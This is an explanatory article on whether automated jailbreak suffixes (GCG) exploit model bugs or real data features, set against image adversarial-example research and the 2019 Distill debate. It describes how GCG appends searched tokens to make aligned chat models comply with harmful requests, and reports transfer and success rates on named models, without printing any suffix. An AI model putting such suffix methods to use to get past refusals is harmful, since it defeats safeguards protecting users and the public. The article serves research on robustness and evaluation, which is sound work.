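# Are jailbreak suffixes features or bugs? The adversarial-features hypothesis applied to language models

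## What are adversarial examples and jailbreak suffixes?

A jailbreak suffix is text added to the end of a request to make a chatbot answer when it would normally refuse. Researchers find these suffixes by automated search, and most look like a jumble of word fragments, stray punctuation, and incomplete instructions. It is not obvious why they work. A suffix might exploit a flaw that one network acquired by accident in training, or it might rely on real patterns in the training text that the network learned correctly but people don't notice.

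If suffixes exploit accidents, developers may be able to remove those accidents without changing the rest of the model's behaviour, but if they exploit regularities that also help the model do its job, removing those could make it less capable. The second explanation comes from research on image classifiers, where people had much the same argument a few years earlier.

### Adversarial examples in images

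An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model err, although a person would still judge it the same way. The standard illustration, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), is a photograph of a panda that the classifier labels "gibbon" after a change too small for anyone to notice.

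The panda comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which also introduced a fast way to make such images. Training a network uses gradients, which show whether slightly increasing each of the network's adjustable numbers would raise or lower the error. One can also compute gradients for an image's pixels while leaving the network fixed. The 2014 method changes every pixel by the same tiny amount, in whichever direction raises the error. Each pixel changes only slightly, but there are many pixels and all the changes push the error up. In one test, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

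"Too small to notice" needs a definition, and researchers usually supply one with a perturbation limit, written ε (epsilon). If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the rule is

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

which means that no pixel may change by more than ε. Without some such rule the whole idea collapses, since one could swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon and the classifier would be right to change its answer. The limit stands in for the claim that a person would still give the old label. Its size is a compromise. As the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual for a widely used software package, points out, a larger ε fools the model more often but makes the change easier for a person to spot.

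Robustness to small bounded changes is a precisely defined problem, but *Position* (2025), which argues that the field has stalled, describes it as largely unsolved. The paper describes the corresponding problems for language models as harder to define and evaluate.

Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network often fools others trained separately. This would be surprising if the examples exploited accidental flaws, because there is no obvious reason for separate networks to have the same flaws. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that two networks trained for the same task are likely to learn the same patterns in the data, including patterns that people cannot see. A change that manipulates one of those patterns would then work on both.

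### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous amount of text, much of it scraped from the internet and a good deal of it objectionable. The pretrained model is good at continuing documents but not yet much use as an assistant, so developers train it further on instructions paired with suitable replies. This teaches it to answer questions instead of merely continuing them.

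Refusal training happens in this later stage. In the common version, people compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences. They then use reinforcement learning to push the chat model toward replies that the second model scores highly, such as polite refusals of dangerous requests.

None of this has to erase what the model learned in pretraining. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, describe alignment as after-the-fact repair of a model that can already produce harmful content. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2, an open chat model from Meta, 50 harmful requests in their original wording, without any attack. They sent each request 100 times, with ordinary randomness in the replies. For half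 of the requests, another language model acting as judge counted at least one reply as real compliance. The sample is small, nobody checked the judge against human labels, and some of the replies were incoherent. Still, the result suggests that refusal is a strong tendency and that the model gives other answers some probability. A suffix therefore only has to make those answers more likely, without teaching the model anything new.

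### GCG, universality and transfer

Before 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, as elaborate scenarios. Zou and colleagues automated the process with a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which produced most of the suffixes that researchers have since studied. GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and searches for tokens to add after it that make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request. This is enough because a model that has begun to comply usually continues. Zou and colleagues describe the model as switching into a kind of "mode".

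The search uses the model's gradients as a guide, much as the image methods do. But words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, so the gradients only help identify promising replacements, which the search then has to test.

Jailbreak suffixes also have no close equivalent of ε, since a person can always see the added text, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. But someone who reads a request with a line of junk at the end would still recognise the same request and expect the same refusal, and in that sense the suffix makes an adversarial example. Some suffixes contained readable phrases that roughly instructed the model to produce the search's target output, even though the search did not favour readable text. This seemed to happen more often when the search covered several requests and several models at once. The observation is anecdotal, and many suffixes showed no such structure.

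Two further properties made the suffixes interesting to people who wanted to explain them. The first is universality, which means that one suffix works on many different requests to the same model. To measure it, Zou and colleagues optimized a single suffix on 25 harmful requests and then tried it on 100 new ones. On Llama 2 it worked for 88% of the first group and 84% of the second. On Vicuna, an open chat model with much weaker refusals, it worked for 100% and 98%. So the suffix had hardly adapted to the particular requests, and it affects how the model handles harmful requests in general.

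As with images, a suffix transfers if it succeeds on a model other than the one the search ran on. The search needs gradients, so it can be used to attack a commercial chatbot with private internals only through transfer. In the paper's results table, suffixes optimized on Vicuna and a second open model, Guanaco, succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2 (the running text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4). Without a suffix, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the requests and GPT-4 with 8.0%. The rates with suffixes count a request as a success if any one of several suffixes worked. The best single short suffix succeeded on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5.

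The success of Vicuna's suffixes against ChatGPT may be partly due to how Vicuna was made. Its makers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it is partly a copy of that model, and image researchers have long known that attacks transfer easily between a model and its copies. Zou and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and propose testing it by making similar copies of Claude or GPT-4 and seeing whether the success rate goes up.

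### What an attack success rate measures

All of these percentages are attack success rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines this rate as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The judge can be a person, a program that checks for certain phrases, or another language model, and the choice greatly affects the rate. Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG against three small open models and scored the results in three ways. A keyword check counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals. A trained classifier gives each reply a risk score. A language model follows written instructions to assess how specific and convincing the reply is. The table shows the percentage of 50 requests for which each judge counted the attack as successful, with the rate for the same requests without a suffix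 in brackets.

| Model | Keyword check | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 34% (0%) | 4% (0%) | 18% (0%) |
| Vicuna | 90% (30%) | 36% (4%) | 34% (24%) |
| Qwen3 | 74% (8%) | 24% (0%) | 28% (0%) |

On Llama 2, the same attack looks eight times as strong under one judge as under another. The Vicuna row is more troubling. In its last column, the suffix adds ten percentage points (five requests out of 50) to what the model would have answered anyway, compared with sixty points under the keyword check. The search in this study was smaller than the original one, so the low figures do not refute the 88% that Zou and colleagues reported for Llama 2, but they show that a percentage alone conveys little.

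The keyword check can count a reply as a success because it isn't a refusal, even if it doesn't help with the request. A different attack puts the request into a language with little training text. Across the three models, the attack's success rate was 96.0% by the keyword check but 2.7% by the language-model judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 replies selected from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

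Better judges exist, though none is perfect. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges with human labels. The best agreed with people on 92.3% of a set of 400 replies, which included replies to GCG attacks. On a second set, which left out plain refusals and so kept the harder cases, more than a third of the "successes" reported by one popular judge were failures according to the human labels. A mistake of that kind pushes the success rate up. (Each set of labels came from a team that had also built one of the six judges, so the ranking deserves some caution.)

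The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ninety attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success, even though the attack itself is no better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing success rates across different numbers of attempts to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. To study why suffixes work, it is safest to compare rates within one study, with the same judge and number of attempts, and to look for large gaps.

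### Two senses of "feature", and what "bug" means

The word "feature" causes a lot of trouble in this debate because researchers use it for two different things. For Ilyas and colleagues a feature is any function that takes an input and returns a number. How furry a picture looks is a feature. It is a useful one if, across the data, the number correlates with the correct label. This is a fact about the data, and it holds before anyone has trained a network on it. (The paper's main concern is with useful features whose correlation a small perturbation can flip, which it labels "non-robust".)

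In interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside networks, a feature is something that a particular trained network represents internally. At each layer, the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. A feature is usually a direction in these activations, meaning a pattern of raising some numbers and lowering others together. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

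Predictive patterns in the data are easy to confuse with directions in a network's activations, because a network that has learned a useful pattern presumably represents it somewhere. Ilyas and colleagues, for example, identify the features a trained classifier uses by taking the activations of its second-to-last layer. But a network could also have an internal direction that tracks nothing predictive in its training data, and pushing hard along it might still change the output. An experiment showing that a suffix moves the activations along a direction connected with refusal is therefore informative, but it does not show that the suffix contains a pattern that predicted anything in the training text. Any input that changes a network's output has to change its activations on the way.

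In this debate, a "bug" is a flaw in one trained model that reflects no predictive pattern in the data, rather than a programming error. Ilyas and colleagues describe the older view of adversarial images in roughly these terms, as aberrations caused by the huge number of dimensions in an image or by statistical flukes in the training set. They do not claim that their own explanation covers every case, and there is no reason why suffixes should all be features or all be bugs.

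In 2023, Zou and colleagues remarked that the features explanation could account for transfer and perhaps for universality. *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too!* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) turned this into the hypothesis that suffixes for large language models (LLMs) are "not mere bugs but may represent features that can dominate the LLM's behavior". The published version, *Unleashing the Unseen* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), keeps the hypothesis under a new title. Both versions also make a weaker claim that is much easier to support, that suffixes "at the very least, can be intentionally designed as such". Someone could show this by building a suffix around a harmless pattern that makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, but that would leave open whether the suffixes GCG finds work the same way.

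## What did the image experiments show?

Fooling a network does not reveal why the attack worked, because exploiting a bug and manipulating a useful feature can produce the same wrong label. To distinguish these explanations, Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on altered versions of standard image datasets, then tested the networks on unaltered images.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

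The paper states its definitions for two classes, with the label y equal to −1 or +1. It rescales each feature f so that its value for an image x, written f(x), averages 0 over the data and has a variance of 1. For some ρ above zero, the feature is ρ-useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over pairs of images and labels from the data. If f tends to be positive for class +1 and negative for class −1, the product y · f(x) is mostly positive and so is its average. With this scaling the average can't exceed 1.

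The second definition brings in an attacker, who may add to each image any change δ from an allowed set Δ. For some γ above zero, the feature is γ-robustly useful if

E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

where "inf" stands for the lowest value that the allowed changes can produce. The attacker can tailor the change to each image, and the correlation has to survive that. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. It helps on ordinary images, but the worst allowed changes drive the average below zero, so that the feature points to the wrong class.

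People affect both definitions only by choosing Δ, the set of changes that count as too small to matter. Neither definition refers to human eyesight. A feature that is robust under one limit on those changes can be non-robust under a looser one.

In this framework, a classifier computes a weighted sum of features and outputs the sign of that sum. Ordinary training gives weight to any feature that correlates with the label, and its objective does not favour ears or a tail over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

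### An invented example

The invented example below shows how a feature can be both highly predictive and easy to reverse. Its structure comes from a model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018).

Suppose each input has 400 weak coordinates, each equal to 0.1y plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where the label y is +1 or −1. The sign of a single coordinate matches the label only about 54% of the time. Averaging all 400 divides the noise's standard deviation by √400 = 20, so the average has a mean of 0.1y and a standard deviation of 0.05. That mean is two standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label about 97.7% of the time.

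If an attacker shifts every coordinate by 0.2 against the label, which is a fifth of the noise already in each coordinate, the average has a mean of −0.1y. Its sign then matches the label only about 2.3% of the time.

If we add one strong coordinate that equals y for 95% of inputs and −y for the rest, moving it by 0.2 turns 1 into 0.8 and leaves its sign unchanged. By the definitions, the usefulness of the strong coordinate falls from 0.90 to 0.70 under attack, while that of the average (rescaled to variance 1) falls from 0.89 to −0.89. The average is therefore a useful, non-robust feature.

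A classifier that uses everything can reach about 99% on unaltered inputs, more than the strong coordinate offers alone. But the extra accuracy has to come from the weak coordinates. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier in this setting errs on at most a share e of ordinary inputs, its accuracy against the attacker is at most

p/(1 − p) · e,

where p is the reliability of the strong coordinate. With p = 0.95 and an error rate of 1%, the cap is 19%. More training data does not help, because the weak coordinates really do predict the label and the best classifier for ordinary inputs uses them.

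In this example, the shift also transfers between classifiers. Any accurate classifier trained on a fresh sample of this data will pool the weak coordinates, so the same shift fools all such classifiers. The experiments address the separate question of whether real photographs contain anything like the weak coordinates.

### Building a "robustified" training set

Because nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete the fragile ones, Ilyas and colleagues used a network to filter them out. They began with adversarial training, which repeatedly looks for the worst allowed change to each image and trains the network on the altered version. This makes the network less likely to rely on features that such changes can reverse.

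Next they took each training image, say a photograph of a frog, and recorded the robust network's activations in its second-to-last layer. They picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels, over 1,000 small steps, until it produced nearly the same activations as the frog. The result went into the new training set with the label "frog". Whatever else the second image contained could not help to predict the label, because they had picked it without regard to class. (This assumes that the adjustment doesn't disturb features that the robust network ignores.)

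Finally, they trained a new network on these images without adversarial training and tested it on the original test set. The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The limit on changes here applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, with pixel values from 0 to 1, whereas the ε described earlier applied to each pixel separately. As a control, they repeated the whole procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

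| Training | Ordinary test images | Under attack, limit 0.25 | Under attack, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Under a mild attack, the accuracy of a network trained on the original images collapses, while a network trained the same way on robustified images still gets almost half the test images right. The pattern held across different architectures, so the robustified images probably don't merely encode the weights of the network used to make them. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, not only on the standard training method.

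The filter is leaky, though. The network trained on robustified images is far weaker under attack than the adversarially trained one, and a later replication found that stronger attacks break it completely. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, limited the change per pixel to 3/255 and then to 8/255. At the smaller limit the network trained on robustified images kept 42.2% accuracy, against 83.2% for adversarial training. At the larger one it kept 2.0%, against 61.6%. (The larger limit permits a total change of length 1.7 or so, more than three times what the original experiment allowed.)

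Crawford and colleagues think that the new network had picked up non-robust features again. To check, they used it as the filter for another dataset, and the images looked much like those an ordinary network produces. If they are right, the robustified set makes non-robust features less useful without removing them. The comparison with ordinary training still holds, at least for small changes.

### Training on labels that look wrong

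The second construction gives more direct evidence about what adversarial changes contain. It goes as follows.

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class. In one version the choice is random. In the other it is always the next class on the list, so every cat gets the target "deer" and every deer gets the target "dog".
3. Alter the image slightly, within the limit, so that the network from step 1 assigns it to the target class.
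4. Store the altered image with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the stored images, and test it on the original test images with their correct labels.

To a person, the training set in step 5 looks mislabelled throughout, with cats labelled "deer", because the alterations are too small to see. In the random version, the new labels have no systematic connection to anything visible in the original photographs, so a network can learn only from the alterations.

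If adversarial changes only exploited bugs, training on them should have taught the second network nothing about real images. Suppose the first network had accidentally put a large weight on a quantity that is just noise in ordinary photographs. The attack would shift that quantity toward the target class in every image, so it would predict the label very well in the new training set, and the second network would learn to use it. But in untouched test photographs the quantity would be noise again, and the second network would do no better than chance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) make this argument in *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to comments on the original paper.

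The new networks did much better than chance. The table gives their accuracy on the original test images. Restricted ImageNet is a set of larger photographs that the researchers sorted into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
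| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The networks also reached 55% (random targets) and 44% (fixed targets) on a separate test set that other researchers collected to imitate CIFAR-10, so the result doesn't come from a peculiarity of the standard test images.

The 64.4% accuracy on Restricted ImageNet is harder to interpret than it looks, because most of the original ImageNet categories in the set are dogs. The paper's class list includes 118 dog categories out of 203. If the test set has equal numbers of images per original category, a program that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. The altered training sets would be unlikely to teach a network to do that, since the random targets are spread evenly across the nine groups and the fixed targets label every dog as something else. Still, the CIFAR-10 figures are safer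 to rely on.

### Why there are two versions

In the version with random targets, some of the 63.3% accuracy might come from ordinary robust features that the attack has nudged. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which the attacker can move by only 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out uncorrelated with the new label, but the attack pushes it toward the target each time, which creates a small positive correlation. A network could learn from that correlation and then do well on real cats and dogs.

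Fixed targets close the loophole. If every cat is relabeled "dog" and every dog "cat", the robust feature's correlation with the new label starts at −1, and the attack can only raise it to −0.9. A network that learned from this feature would call cats dogs in the test. Robust features therefore lower the new network's test accuracy, so whatever accuracy it has must come from something else.

In the training set, images that looked like deer had the label "dog", while images with an added, invisible "deer" pattern had the label "deer". Shown an unaltered test photograph of a deer, a network that relied on the visible animal would answer "dog", and one that relied on the pattern would answer "deer". When Ilyas and colleagues tested a network trained this way, it gave the true class ("deer" in this example) for 43.7% of the test images and the shifted class ("dog") for 16.2%.

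They also ran the procedure with an adversarially trained network in step 1. Small changes seldom alter such a network's answers, so alterations made with it should carry little non-robust signal. The new network gave the true class for only 5.8% of images and the shifted class for 65.5%, because it had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels. With random targets, the same control gave the true class for 25.2% of images. This is well above chance and suggests that the loophole matters in practice. The fixed-target result is therefore stronger evidence, even though its accuracy of 43.7% is lower.

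### Replications, and how much the features matter

Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. The random-target result is very close to the original. The fixed-target result is ten points below the original, though still more than three times chance.

The random version also works on medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tried it on five collections, and the new networks beat chance on all of them. Accuracy was 59.24% on one set of tissue images, where guessing would get 11%, and 81.62% on a pneumonia set, where guessing would get 50%. These figures are averaged across classes, so a common class can't inflate them as dogs might in Restricted ImageNet. But the experiments used only random targets, so the loophole remains.

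Their study also gives an idea of how much accuracy an ordinary classifier gains from non-robust features. On the tissue images, a network free to use every feature scored 88.55%, and an adversarially trained one scored 76.08%. On a set of eye scans the figures were 82.90% and 72.60%, so a hospital that insisted on robust features would get less accurate results.

That holds only while new images resemble the training images. When the team degraded the test images with blur, noise, compression and contrast changes, the adversarially trained network became the more accurate one. Accuracy on the tissue images fell to 45.78% for that network and 24.89% for the ordinary one. A feature is defined as useful if it correlates with the correct label on a particular distribution of data, so a real pattern in one collection of images can be of little help in another.

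### Predicting which networks an attack transfers to

Ilyas and colleagues explained transfer by proposing that separate networks learn the same patterns, and they also drew a testable prediction from this explanation. Some network designs may be better than others at picking up the non-robust features that a given network uses. Those designs should learn more from that network's relabelled images and be easier to fool with its adversarial examples.

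They used a ResNet-50, a common design for image classifiers, to build the fixed-target training set. They trained five different architectures on it and measured each one's accuracy on the original test images. They also trained ordinary classifiers with the same five architectures on the original data and measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled them. The architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often. The pattern held when they counted only cases where the second network gave the exact wrong label the attacker had chosen. A network may misclassify an altered image for many reasons, but it is unlikely to give the attacker's chosen label by accident.

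Five points are weak evidence of a trend, and some other property of the designs could explain both measurements. A design that resembles the ResNet-50 might learn its quirks as well as its useful features. But quirks alone would not explain the accuracy on real photographs, so the experiment is more informative when combined with the relabelling result.

### Two measures of distance

The paper also contains a mathematical model in which one can work out exactly where the vulnerability comes from. Each class is a cloud of points with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The two clouds have the same shape, described by a covariance matrix Σ, and their centres are at μ and −μ. The learner estimates μ and Σ from the data and labels a new point x by

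sign(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ).

When the coordinates vary independently, each coordinate's weight is its mean divided by its variance. A coordinate with very little variance can therefore get a large weight even if the classes differ only slightly along it.

The attacker's limit uses Euclidean distance, which treats all directions alike, but the classifier in effect uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures steps relative to the spread of the data in each direction. A step that is small in Euclidean distance can therefore be very large in Mahalanobis distance.

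For example, suppose coordinate A has means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and coordinate B has means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The two coordinates separate the classes equally well, and together they classify about 99.8% of points correctly. The weights are 1/0.25 = 4 for A and 0.1/0.0025 = 40 for B, so a typical point of the positive class scores 4 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 8. If the attacker lowers B by 0.2, the typical score falls to 4 − 4 = 0, and the classifier can only guess. The attacker would have to lower A by 2 to get the same result.

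The general result concerns an attacker who pays a penalty C for the size of the change. In d dimensions, the extra loss that this attacker can inflict on the ordinary classifier is

tr[(I + (C·Σ − I)⁻¹)²] − d,

where I is the identity matrix and tr adds up the diagonal entries. Directions with little spread contribute most. For a fixed total variance, the loss is smallest when the data spread equally in every direction, which is when the two measures of distance agree up to scale.

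Adversarial training, in this model, changes how the learner describes the spread. It finds the same centres, but for small enough limits it replaces Σ with

½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²),

where λ gets smaller as the attacker's limit grows. With 1/λ = 0.0036, B's variance goes from 0.0025 to 0.0081 and its weight drops from 40 to about 12, while A's weight only slips from 4 to 3.9. The learner acts as if B were noisier than it is, and relies on it less.

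The model shows that the explanation is coherent, but not that photographs have this structure. The evidence that they do is the relabelling experiment. The model also doesn't establish how much accuracy a classifier must lose to become robust. In the setting of Tsipras and colleagues, the data force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues give another example, in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training produces a fragile one.

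### Other causes of adversarial examples

Several older explanations can still be part of the answer after these results. One attributes adversarial examples to overfitting, in which chance patterns in the training sample distort the boundary between classes. The relabelled images are evidence against overfitting as the full explanation, since chance patterns would not help on new photographs. Another explanation is that robust learning needs more data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and think it follows from their own view, because a learner that discards non-robust features gets less information from each image.

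Ilyas et al. (2019) say in a footnote that their findings "do not preclude the possibility of adversarial vulnerability also arising from other phenomena". The footnote cites Nakkiran (2019), who in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* built adversarial images that do not transfer to other networks or teach a new network anything useful. The formal definitions in Ilyas et al. are also looser than the experiments. Goh (2019) pointed this out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* with a feature that mixes a useful robust part with a useless fragile one.

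Engstrom and colleagues argue that fixing every bug would not eliminate adversarial examples, because a bug-free network trained only for accuracy could still learn features that an attacker can reverse. They add that they never meant to say that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that the dataset alone produces them, since the data may contain patterns that only certain architectures can learn.

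## How did the replies change the claim about images?

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, with answers from the original team. The commenters accepted that a network can learn from relabelled adversarial images, but disagreed about what it learns and whether every adversarial image would be useful for training.

### Adversarial images that teach nothing

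Nakkiran tried to build adversarial images that contain no useful features. An ordinary attack follows the gradient toward the target class, so it can add useful features even if the network has flaws that would have been enough to fool it. For example, an attack that gets the network to label a dog as a "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer, which is weak evidence for "plane" because planes usually appear against the sky.

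To keep such evidence out, he trained ten more networks on CIFAR-10 with the same design but different random starting weights. He then looked for small changes to a picture of a dog that made the attacked network classify it as a plane while the other ten still classified it as a dog. A change that made the picture more plane-like would have affected the other ten as well. He tested the changes on a new network not used in the search, and then repeated the fixed-target experiment.

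| | Ordinary attack, per-pixel limit | Non-transferring attack, per-pixel limit | Ordinary attack, Euclidean limit | Non-transferring attack, Euclidean limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Fools a new network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| After training on the altered images: true class | 23.7% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| After training on the altered images: shifted class | 40.4% | 75.9% | 27.3% | 70.8% |

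The non-transferring images almost always fool their target network but hardly ever fool others. A network trained on them learns nothing from the alterations that helps it classify real photographs. It learns to attach the wrong labels to the visible content, so its accuracy on them is far below the 10% it would get by guessing.

Crawford and colleagues repeated this in 2026 and got 7.8% accuracy with fixed targets and 11.3% with random targets. The random-target result is more informative because random labels don't teach the network a misleading rule about the visible content. Accuracy this close to chance therefore means there was almost nothing to learn.

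The original team, Engstrom and colleagues, agreed that these images exploit bugs. Their paper had found that attacks transfer more easily to network designs that learn more from relabelled images. Nakkiran's images transfer poorly, and networks learn little from them. When the team added them to the plot of this relationship, the new point fell on the same trend line.

They also argued, less securely, that networks rely more on invisible alterations than on visible content when the two point to different labels. They cited their own fixed-target result, in which the network predicted the true class 43.7% of the time and the shifted class 16.2%. Nakkiran found the opposite with an ordinary attack and a per-pixel limit (23.7% true, 40.4% shifted). He used a smaller network and different limits, so the result may depend on such choices. Still, 23.7% is well above chance, so the network did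 learn something from the ordinary attack's alterations.

### Fragile networks from simple data

Nakkiran also described a toy problem whose data, he argued, have no fragile features on any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white (pixel values of −1 or 1), with a little random noise added to each pixel, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. A simple linear rule can tell black from white even if an attacker moves every pixel by 0.9.

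He trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. A network that calls one black square "white" and nearly identical squares "black" has to change its output steeply over tiny distances, and an attacker can exploit that steepness. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, before it had memorized the wrong labels. Training on the same squares without label noise or overfitting doesn't produce the fragility, which Engstrom and colleagues took as more evidence that the dataset matters.

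Nakkiran declined to use the original paper's definition of a non-robust feature because he thought it was vacuous. For any robust feature, one can construct a second function that matches it on every image in the data but varies wildly between those images. The second function is just as useful but not at all robust, so under the definition every dataset contains non-robust features, even one made of black and white squares.

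### Two ways to make a useful, fragile feature

Goh found a related problem in the definition. For a feature that is a weighted sum of pixels, with weights a, he showed that usefulness under attack splits into two parts:

E[y · f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖∗ / ‖a‖Σ.

The first part is the feature's ordinary usefulness, and the second is how much an attacker can take away from it. In the second part, ‖a‖Σ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum across the data, and ‖a‖∗ is the furthest the sum can move per unit of allowed change. For a per-pixel limit, ‖a‖∗ is the total of the absolute weights. A feature is fragile if an attacker can move it a long way compared with how much it varies naturally.

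Goh used this formula to look for fragile but useful features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. He started from the main directions in which the images vary. The directions that capture fine detail were less robust and less useful. No single direction was clearly both useful and fragile, so he had to combine directions to get such a feature.

One way to get a useful, non-robust feature is to pool many fragile features that each predict very little, as in the earlier invented example with 400 weak coordinates. Goh considers this closest to what the original paper had in mind. The other way is to mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Suppose coordinate A always equals the label and coordinate B is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The feature A + 20B has a standard deviation of √2 and a usefulness of 1/√2, or about 0.71. An attacker who may move each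 coordinate by 0.1 can move the sum by 2.1, which lowers its usefulness to (1 − 2.1)/√2, or about −0.78. By the definition this is a useful, non-robust feature, although only its robust part predicts anything.

The fixed-target experiment can tell the two apart. If real networks depended on mixtures like A + 20B, the attack would mostly move B. A new network would learn to use B, which is noise in real photographs, and to attach the wrong label to A. It would do worse than chance on the test, as Nakkiran's networks did. The networks in the original experiment did far better than chance, so real networks must depend on more than mixtures. Ilyas and colleagues added this point to their revised paper. Goh called finding a definition that separates the two cases an open problem.

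### How much leaks through robust features

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated how much of the random-target accuracy comes from leakage, meaning robust features that the attack has nudged toward the new label. He took the ten features of an adversarially trained linear classifier for CIFAR-10, because one can calculate how much a small change affects a linear feature. He then trained a new linear classifier on only those ten features of the relabelled images.

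The classifier scored 23.5% on real test images after training with random targets, and 6.81% after training with fixed ones. The original paper's control, which used an adversarially trained network, gave similar scores of 25.2% and 5.8%. Two quite different methods therefore suggest that leakage occurs with random targets but not with fixed ones.

Goh compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, but this seems to be the wrong total. The original paper reports 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet. Goh used CIFAR-10, for which the paper's random-target result is 63.3%. Guessing would give 10%, so robust features explain at least 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or about a quarter. A richer set of robust features might explain more.

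Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-target version for this reason, and Goh agreed that it gives stronger evidence. Goh's result mainly affects work that relies only on random targets.

### Learning from ordinary mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the experiment needed adversarial alterations. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for just two passes through the data, and it reached 63.1% test accuracy. He then had it label all 50,000 training images and discarded the ones it labelled correctly. This left 18,768 unaltered images, all with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these images and labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set.

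He went further by having a network that recognizes handwritten digits label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labeled "8". He then trained a new network on the labeled pictures. It had never seen a digit, but it classified 91.04% of real ones correctly.

Wallace's explanation is distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs and so acquires some of what the other has learned. The wrong labels come from a network that has already learned something about the task, and its mistakes partly reflect what it learned. If the original experiment works the same way, its adversarial changes to the images are only one way to get such labels.

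The original team, Engstrom and colleagues, did not think this contradicted their view. A half-trained network may have learned that frogs often appear against green backgrounds, and so call a horse in a field a "frog". A second network can learn from that mistake that green goes with frogs, which is often true. The team calls this feature distillation and argues that it could help on real photographs only if the first network had learned something useful.

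They also pointed to Nakkiran's non-transferring images. The labels on those images match the attacked network's answers as well as the labels in the original experiment do, but a new network learns nothing useful from them. If matching another network's answers were enough, the new network should have learned from Nakkiran's images too. This seems to me a good answer to the strongest version of the objection.

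Wallace's result shows that a training set can look completely mislabelled to a person and still teach a network through visible cues such as a green background. Good accuracy after such training therefore does not prove that the network used invisible cues. Proving that requires a control such as fixed targets.

### A special case of superficial correlation?

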